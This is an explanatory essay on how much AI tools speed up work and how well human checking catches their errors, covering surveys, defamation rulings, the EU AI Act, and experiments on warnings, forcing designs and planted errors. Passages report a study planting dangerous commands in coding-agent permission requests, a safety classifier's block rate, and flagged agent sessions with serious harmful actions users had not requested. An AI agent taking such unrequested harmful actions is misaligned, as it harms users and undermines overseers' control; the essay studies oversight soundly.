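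In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders, how much AI added to their work. The median answer was that it tripled their speed. Their median estimates for the value of what they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question.

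Speed and value can differ because people use fast tools for work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked many times faster, but she has not saved a week if she would never have built it by hand. People who keep an unreliable tool because it is fast may be counting time saved on work they didn't need to do.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people approached by email replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

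Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. METR was measuring a slowdown during those months. The two groups did different work, so this does not prove the respondents wrong, but it does show how poorly such impressions can substitute for a measurement. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Nobody had to pay, and some of those who offered more than their entire salary are very unlikely to have meant it.

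More recent evidence strongly suggests that better models save time on some work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Because everyone had the same task, people couldn't hold back the jobs they least wanted to do by hand. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much time people save by using AI at all.

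A tool that saves its user time may create work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own, the delay came in code review, where colleagues inspect changes before the company adopts them. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer who says that an agent saves her hours may be right about her own work, even though her colleagues spend time finding the agent's mistakes.

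## How much protection users' checking provides

Companies that sell AI models warn that the models make mistakes, and they expect users to catch those mistakes. OpenAI's *Business terms* make each customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs, with human review where appropriate. This treats users as a safeguard, but the protection they provide depends on how often they check outputs and how many errors they find.

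### Disclaimers in court

Such warnings have helped a company win a lawsuit. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link he gave it, but after further requests it produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

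The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The warnings mattered to the first ground. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*). He had also seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The court held that such a user would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

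According to the ABA Journal, Riehl checked the accusation, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. But he sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to see that something was wrong. The ruling concerns what one well-informed reader would have believed, and does not show how often other users check.

According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters had objected that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. Tedone thinks the court's reasoning may become harder to defend as people trust AI more and check its answers less.

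A Munich court took a different view in May 2026, after Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court rejected the defence that users have a duty to verify, because the overview read as a complete answer and had no visible warning that it might be unreliable, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). Users could have checked the overview easily, because its text linked to sources (LG München I, 2026). One source was a law firm's warning about a different company, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university.

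The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google says it will appeal. American law is unsettled too. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck go ahead with defamation claims over Bard, Google's earlier chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026).

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

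The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. The second person adds very little if the same lookalikes fool both of them.

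Nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works, because lawmakers have postponed it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

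Making people aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, an official who has thirty seconds for each case can know about automation bias and still have no time to check.

### The arithmetic of a partial check

Suppose that a share p of a tool's outputs are wrong, a user checks a share k of all outputs, and each check catches a share d of the errors it covers. The share of outputs that are uncaught errors is then

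p(1 − kd)

If 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and a user checks 20% of the outputs and catches 80% of the errors in those, she catches 16% of all the errors. This leaves errors in 4.2% of the outputs.

| Share of outputs checked (k) | Check catches 50% | Check catches 80% | Check catches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

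The table shows how many errors remain when the tool errs 5% of the time. A user who checks one output in five can remove at most a fifth of the errors, however good her checks are. If her checks catch 80% of the errors in the outputs she examines, she would have to check 62.5% of outputs to halve the total.

The formula assumes that she checks right and wrong outputs equally often. If her doubts lead her to check wrong outputs more often, she catches more errors with the same amount of checking. For example, if the 20% of outputs she checks include half of all the errors, only 3% of outputs are uncaught errors.

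### Measured rates of checking and catching

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online about how they looked for health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for this, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked the chatbot's answers, and 30 said they had followed its advice. Even if all 12 were among those 30, the other 18 followed the advice without checking it against another source.

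The survey included only 63 chatbot users, so the true share who cross-check could plausibly be between 11% and 30%. That figure is also a share of people, while k is a share of outputs, and someone who reports cross-checking may have done it only once. People were less likely to cross-check chatbots than search engines, health websites, forums or social media, but they were also less likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Some of those who didn't check had presumably decided to ignore the answer, so they had no need to check it.

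People checked far more in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which the chatbot was wrong half the time. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 54 for between one and five, and 63 for none, so people looked elsewhere on somewhere between 46% and 64% of all questions. That is probably well above the everyday rate, because every page had a web search button, and participants earned a small reward for accuracy and knew that a browser extension was recording the sites they visited.

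This checking seems to have caught few errors. When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more ordinary websites were not measurably more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead, which would make any check less effective. People who visited other AI sources were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear only when the chatbot was right, so a second AI model seems to have helped people accept right answers more than detect wrong ones.

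#### A planted dangerous command

The largest direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

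Testers who didn't read the request and testers who read it but missed the danger both approved it, so the study measures the product kd. That product was 13.6%, close to the 16% in the worked example. If 5% of a tool's outputs were wrong and users caught errors at this rate, 4.3% of all outputs would be uncaught errors.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Still, there were many testers, and the true rate among similar people is probably no higher than 16%. In the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, nobody who received the wrong figures caught the error.

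Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that screens each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently hard for people to recognize as dangerous too. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers mainly refused commands that the classifier also blocked.

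### Automation complacency

Researchers use the term *automation complacency* for monitoring a machine too little. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds general agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. As Moray objected, the second element requires working out how often the person should have checked.

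*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises the standard account, which comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Complacency and automation bias both result in a lack of monitoring, and attention is central to each. Automation bias may arise because accepting the machine's advice takes the least mental effort.

Attention is limited, so an operator with several jobs to do will focus mostly on those that need her, and least on a machine that has worked all morning. This would explain why complacency tends to increase when people are busy. Complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, which suggests that training people to do the task is not enough to prevent it.

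Users are worse at catching a machine's errors when it is more reliable. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Someone who supervised such a system for a full working life of 80,000 hours would have less than a 1% chance of ever seeing it fail.

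Clinicians have the same difficulty with diagnostic software. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch such a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This is a problem because a false all-clear may not lead to the further tests that usually expose a false alarm.

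Anthropic's testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with fading attention, since the commands were no less dangerous later in a session. But testers who had just seen 50 harmless requests also had some reason to think dangerous ones were rare, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

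### What experienced users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how users supervise Claude Code. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

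Anthropic's researchers conclude that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, saying that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

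Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had enough help by then or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold at every level of experience, experienced users correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns, and new users do so in between 1% and 2%.

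Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users paid no more attention than before. A user who approves each step can refuse one before it runs and has less need to interrupt, so switching approvals off should raise the number of interruptions. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

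#### What is lost when approvals go

Experienced users who stop approving each action may not lose much protection. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve just as many if 97% were harmless. The planted commands are better evidence, and they suggest that approval stops only about one dangerous action in seven.

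Interruptions are weak in a different way, because they come after the agent has started. An interruption can still correct a poor approach to a long task, but it comes too late if the agent has just deleted a database. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, though it used its own AI model to classify them.

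If experienced users were directing their attention better, they should be more involved where the work is difficult, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. In Claude Code, however, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. They also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single step. A plan is worth reading because it settles many later steps at once, although a user may reject one without finding a mistake, because she wants something else.

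Letting users interrupt a tool instead of asking them to approve its actions first probably loses little protection, but nobody has shown that it adds any. Researchers could test this by inserting simulated harmful actions into sessions that run without approval and counting how many of them users stop in time.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the classifier by default instead of manual approval. To support the change, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

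### Checking where it matters

The formula p(1 − kd) counts every error equally, so it understates how much checking protects users who save their checks for important work. Suppose an error in one of every twenty outputs would do 100 times as much harm as an error in any of the others. A user who checks only those important outputs and catches 80% of the errors in them removes 4% of all errors but 67% of the expected harm.

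People do say they check this way. The news readers in the Northwestern interviews went to established outlets for high-stakes stories. The expert programmers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. That is far below the 97% approval rate for permission requests, which suggests that the same kind of person can check some outputs carefully and others carelessly.

People can often tell in advance how much is at stake, but not whether the tool will be wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people looked at ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was right made no measurable difference to whether they looked. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did better when its answer was wrong but worse when it was right, because they also rejected correct answers. They rated the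 difficulty after answering, so some may have rated a question as hard because their search had turned up a different answer.

### Errors the user can't see and harm she doesn't bear

Users can check an answer against their own knowledge only if they know something about the subject. Riehl could tell that the accusation against Walters was odd because he knew the foundation. Someone who searches for an unfamiliar publisher and reads that it runs a scam has no such knowledge to check the claim against. People also tend to get the most benefit from a tool, which keeps them using it, when they know little about the subject and are least able to catch its mistakes. Drivers, for example, relied on route guidance more in unfamiliar areas.

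Feeling knowledgeable about a topic doesn't protect users much either. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic agreed with it more often and were less accurate. Those who reported knowing more about how chatbots work were more accurate. Knowing about chatbots may therefore help users more than feeling familiar with the topic, though this is a correlation based on self-rated knowledge.

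Users have even less reason to check when an error harms someone else. UTS describes a graphic designer at the *Sydney Morning Herald* who illustrated a story about a child who disappeared in 1970. Google's AI summary wrongly named the designer as the alleged murderer. A reader who believed this would have lost nothing, and the designer could not make readers check.

The number of readers makes this worse. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) reports that AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10% of the time in tests, and that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If one search in ten showed an overview, 50 billion overviews a year would contain mistakes. If users removed 16% of these errors, as in the worked example, 42 billion would remain.

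A reader who checks an overview also protects only herself, because the next person may see the same false claim. The Munich publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February 2026. The publishers say a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which protected people who would never have checked.

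## Tests of interfaces meant to increase checking

By the earlier formula, c < pdL, a check is worth making when it takes less time than the loss it prevents on average. A designer who wants people to check more can make checking quicker, change what they believe about the risk of an error, or stop them from accepting an answer immediately. Researchers have tried all three. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that such changes helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice in seven, made them worse at it in five, and had no explicit effect in six.

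An experiment has to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and a new interface leads people to reject one answer in ten at random. Out of 1,000 answers, they will reject 5 wrong ones and 95 right ones. The interface is a 10% improvement if the experiment counts only the wrong answers people accept, but its users are no better at telling which answers are wrong.

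### Making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the way out of mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people who saw the route could check the suggestion by following it instead of solving the maze.

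In the small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The small mazes were so easy that the drawing saved hardly any effort. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route. Another group got the route in words ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but took much longer to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.

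The researchers then made the errors obvious by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the sample was so small that up to 18% of users might still do so occasionally.

The drawn route probably improved people's calibration and did not just make them suspicious of the AI. In the largest mazes, it raised the share of exits that people got right. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so a general loss of trust in the AI would probably have lowered that share.

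People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the account predicts for higher stakes. In the last experiment, participants chose between full pay for a maze with only a suggestion and lower pay for one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route, which was easier to check, than for a written one. This was worth only about two cents, but there is little other evidence of users paying for a safeguard.

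These explanations were better than most real ones because the researchers had designed them to expose every error. A chatbot that gets a date wrong may give a fluent but wrong reason for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is incorrect. It also cites a more practical equivalent of the drawn route, software that helped users verify a data analysis by dividing it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

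#### Links and highlighted claims

A link to a source can work like the drawn route if it leads quickly to the passage that supports the claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when a language model's responses listed sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and felt more confident in their own answers. The responses did not explain how the sources supported the answer, so users were spared a search but still had to read the page to check the claim.

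Links can also reassure people who never open them, such as some of the news readers interviewed for the Tow Center's report. A list of sources may therefore lead some users to check more and others to check less, which an average would not show.

Highlighting doubtful claims, which helped users in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, saves time in a different way, by showing people where to look, but it can also give them a reason not to check the rest. In the earlier example, an uncaught error loses 400 minutes and a check catches 80% of errors. Suppose that a check takes 12 minutes and the tool errs 5% of the time. Checking every output is then worthwhile, and leaves uncaught errors in 1% of outputs. If the tool highlights a fifth of its outputs, and these contain half of the errors, a highlighted output is wrong 12.5% of the time and well worth checking. The others are wrong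 only about 3% of the time, too rarely to justify 12 minutes each.

A user who responds sensibly will check only the highlighted outputs. She saves 1.6 minutes per task, but 3% of outputs are now uncaught errors, three times as many as before. Researchers testing highlighting therefore have to count both the errors people miss in the unhighlighted text and those they find in the highlighted text.

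### Changing what users believe about the risk

The easiest way to make people think about errors is to warn them that errors happen. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

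The students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that warnings do nothing. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have cut the figure to about 8% or doubled it to about 32%. The students also already gave the advice little weight, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. And because either diagnosis could be right, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

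Such warnings are also unlikely to help much because a line that appears under every answer doesn't show which answer is wrong, and regular users already know that chatbots make mistakes. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a review of research on AI advisers offered by organisations. The review concluded that warning labels may be a weak safeguard.

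If a warning did discourage people, the company displaying it might remove it to avoid losing business. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn on the effect of dropping medical disclaimers: "It's increasing the usage."

Longer instruction doesn't fully protect users either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial couldn't measure how much it helped.

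Some messages reduce reliance without giving information about errors. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing assistant when the researchers presented it as having values. That may be welcome if people were letting the assistant write too much. But the framing doesn't help them find bad sentences, so lower reliance alone doesn't show that their reliance was better calibrated.

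#### Accuracy records and feedback

A record of how often a tool has been right gives users more information than a general warning does, but it can lead them to check either more or less. In the original example, where a check takes 8 minutes, a user who believes that the tool errs 2% of the time does not check it, although the true rate is 4%. If she sees an accurate record, she will start checking. She will then gain 8.8 minutes per task instead of 4, and uncaught errors will fall from 4% of outputs to 0.8%.

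Another user believes that a tool errs 4% of the time when the true rate is 2%. The same kind of record will lead her to stop checking, and uncaught errors will rise from 0.4% to 2%. Both users end up better calibrated, and both save time. If a company publishes an accuracy record to get its customers to check more, they may check less instead, especially if the tool is good.

An accuracy record is also an average, so it doesn't show which answer to doubt. Prompt feedback on particular answers is more informative. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it more than halved the share of people who followed an always-wrong adviser. But anyone who could supply the right answer promptly would seldom need the tool, so such feedback is mostly available in training.

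#### Letting trainees see the tool fail

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. Those who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared experiencing an aid's failures with being warned about them. Twenty-four engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

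Later the aid missed a fault without notice. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, but the trained students learned it when a missed fault could do no harm.

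The students also became more careful only about the kind of error they had seen. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Those who had seen it miss alarms watched for missed alarms but did not check its diagnoses any more than the others did. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Similarly, a lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a case might look up every case it cites and still not check whether a real case supports the argument.

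In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students to see how long the effect lasts. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It was then right for 5 or 20 faults before it gave another wrong diagnosis. That last diagnosis fooled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20%) and 2 of the 44 who had (5%).

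Among students who worked through 20 faults, those who had seen the aid fail early looked at 97% of the information needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The difference lasted for the whole two-hour session, even though the first group's trust in the aid largely recovered. The additional checking took no measurable extra time. The researchers did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some of the improvement could have come from general suspicion.

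Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the figures without taking them in. Counting clicks on sources would have classed all five as careful users.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports let baggage screeners experience errors during ordinary work. Real weapons are so rare that screeners get little practice at finding them and almost no feedback. Software therefore adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test.

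The psychologists Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether such tests help people find real targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only one screen in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed 50 test screens with 250 real ones. Each test screen contained a T, which the software circled in red after the student answered. Other students saw their test screens together in the middle of the block, and half of those screens contained no T.

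Students found more of the real targets with either arrangement than without tests. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, so the students were not simply reporting a T whenever they were unsure. They took about 8% longer to decide that a screen was empty, and they had a fifth more screens to check.

In a further experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the tests mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared in the tests more often. The spacecraft students learned a similarly narrow lesson. This matters for chatbots because their errors vary so much. An office worker trained with planted wrong dates might check dates but overlook a missing clause.

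The researchers concluded that tests work because they make targets seem more common than they are, not because of the feedback alone. A manager who plants errors is therefore deliberately making workers overestimate how common errors are. That may still be justified when errors mostly harm other people, since workers who estimate the error rate correctly will then check too little.

With planted errors, an employer also doesn't have to raise bonuses as the tool improves, as it would with bonuses for correct work. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, and a check takes 8 minutes and catches 80% of errors, a bonus of 200 minutes' pay for each planted error caught makes checking worthwhile. The bonus needed is the same whether the tool itself errs once in 20 outputs or once in 1,000.

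Outside an airport, planted errors that a worker misses will leave false statements in real briefs and medical notes unless someone removes them. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands shows that errors can be planted in work with an AI agent, but it did not test whether people would catch more of them with practice.

### Making people wait or answer first

Some interfaces interrupt people who are about to accept an answer without thinking. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine for measures such as checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on people recruited online. Their analysis covered 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient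 in 75% of the meals.

In one version, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low, but this made no significant difference.

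When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
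| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The paper doesn't give the middle row, but it can be estimated from the other two because the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Forcing made people more selective, raising their accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowering it by only about 5 when the AI was right. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Out of 100 meals, people therefore gained about five correct answers on bad advice and lost about four on good advice, so their overall performance was no better than before.

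Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a meal plan, following bad advice is about as harmful as ignoring good advice, so the interruptions gain almost nothing. A pharmacist may lose a minute by ignoring a correct suggestion but may injure a patient by accepting a wrong dose, so she could reasonably put up with several needless doubts to avoid one such error. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs did much worse than people who had no AI.

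The method doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another study it cites, users who saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest accepted fewer wrong answers than users who got no explanation, but more than users who saw the whole solution. Withholding part of the solution can make people think, but it also makes the answer harder to check.

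Delays have also been disappointing in research on visual search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues note that people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before responding. People may not use the extra time to check.

### Whether people put up with the interruption

Participants in these experiments could not turn off the interruptions, but users of real products often can. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The researchers warn that users may resist such designs and adopt simpler ones.

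When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Their rate of choosing the whole replacement correctly rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for other participants. But they also liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the other participants' ratings hardly changed. The people who benefit most from these designs may therefore be the first to stop using them.

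Claude Code's permission requests are an everyday example of forcing, and many experienced users work without them. People get used to dismissing an interruption that appears before every action when nearly all the actions are harmless.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that software should interrupt people only when this is likely to improve the decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and what the user is like. For someone who asks a chatbot 60 questions a day, a 30-second wait before every answer adds up to half an hour, but a wait before one answer in ten adds up to three minutes. Such a system would need a good estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Without one, it would interrupt people at the wrong moments and leave them less wary of the answers it let through.

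Planted errors don't depend on the user's consent in the same way. Many countries require them in baggage screening, and American screeners who fall below a set standard must take remedial training. An employer could impose something similar on staff who use AI, but someone using a chatbot at home would have little reason to keep a version with extra mistakes planted in it.

Changes that make checking quicker are the least likely to make people stop using a tool, because they save effort. The maze participants gave up pay for such a change, and the new spoken directions for the junction at Little Brickhill require no extra effort from drivers. It is less certain that people will keep using an easier check once it is no longer new. The experiments with mazes, meals and the simulated spacecraft each measured behaviour in a single session, the longest lasting about two hours. A chatbot user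 may go for weeks without finding an error, and each check that finds nothing gives her another reason to skip the next one.

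## Tests of changes in how the model answers

A chatbot can include a warning in the answer itself, for example by beginning with "I'm not sure, but". The reader sees it without clicking or waiting, and it applies only to that answer. Such warnings are useful if the answers that contain them are wrong more often than others, and if people treat those answers differently.

### Phrases that express doubt

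Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 Americans recruited online. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and they could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four of the eight questions. In one of these three groups, the answers expressed no doubt. In another, half of the answers opened with doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the last, half opened with impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but it seems like".

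| | No doubt shown | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were more accurate. Impersonal doubt led to smaller changes that could be due to chance. Even the people shown first-person doubt did no better than those who had no AI, so the phrases mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

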